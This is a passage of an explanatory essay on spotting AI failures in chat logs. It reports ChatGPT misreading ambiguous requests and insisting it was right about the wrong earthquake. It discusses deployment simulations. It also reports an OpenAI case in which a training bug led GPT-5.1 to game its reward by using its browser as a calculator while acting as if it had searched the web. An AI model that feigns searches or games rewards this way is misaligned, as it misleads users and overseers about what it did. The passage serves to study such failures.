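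Two of Sheahan's examples are misreadings of an unclear reference, like the request to delete "the old branch". One user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, but the wording could mean either certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user lost all the data. Another user had felt an earthquake and asked where its centre was, but ChatGPT described a different earthquake and kept insisting it was right. Sheahan doesn't report how common such cases are, and the method will miss misreadings that leave the user satisfied.

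Deployment simulations could help measure failures that users don't report. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that they give better estimates of how often a model will misbehave in use than traditional tests, which may cover too narrow a range of situations. But even when a simulation is based on real requests, researchers still need a way to determine what each user wanted.

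Gaming can be even harder to recognise in a chat log, because the score that encouraged it may have existed only during training. The clearest example is in an OpenAI passage quoted by a forum user, Jayjader. A training bug had rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of its web browser. The released model then used the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, and this made up most of its deceptive behaviour in deployment. Users' requests included no score, so a reader of the logs would have seen only a misleading claim about a search. OpenAI could connect the behaviour to a faulty reward because it knew how it had trained the model.
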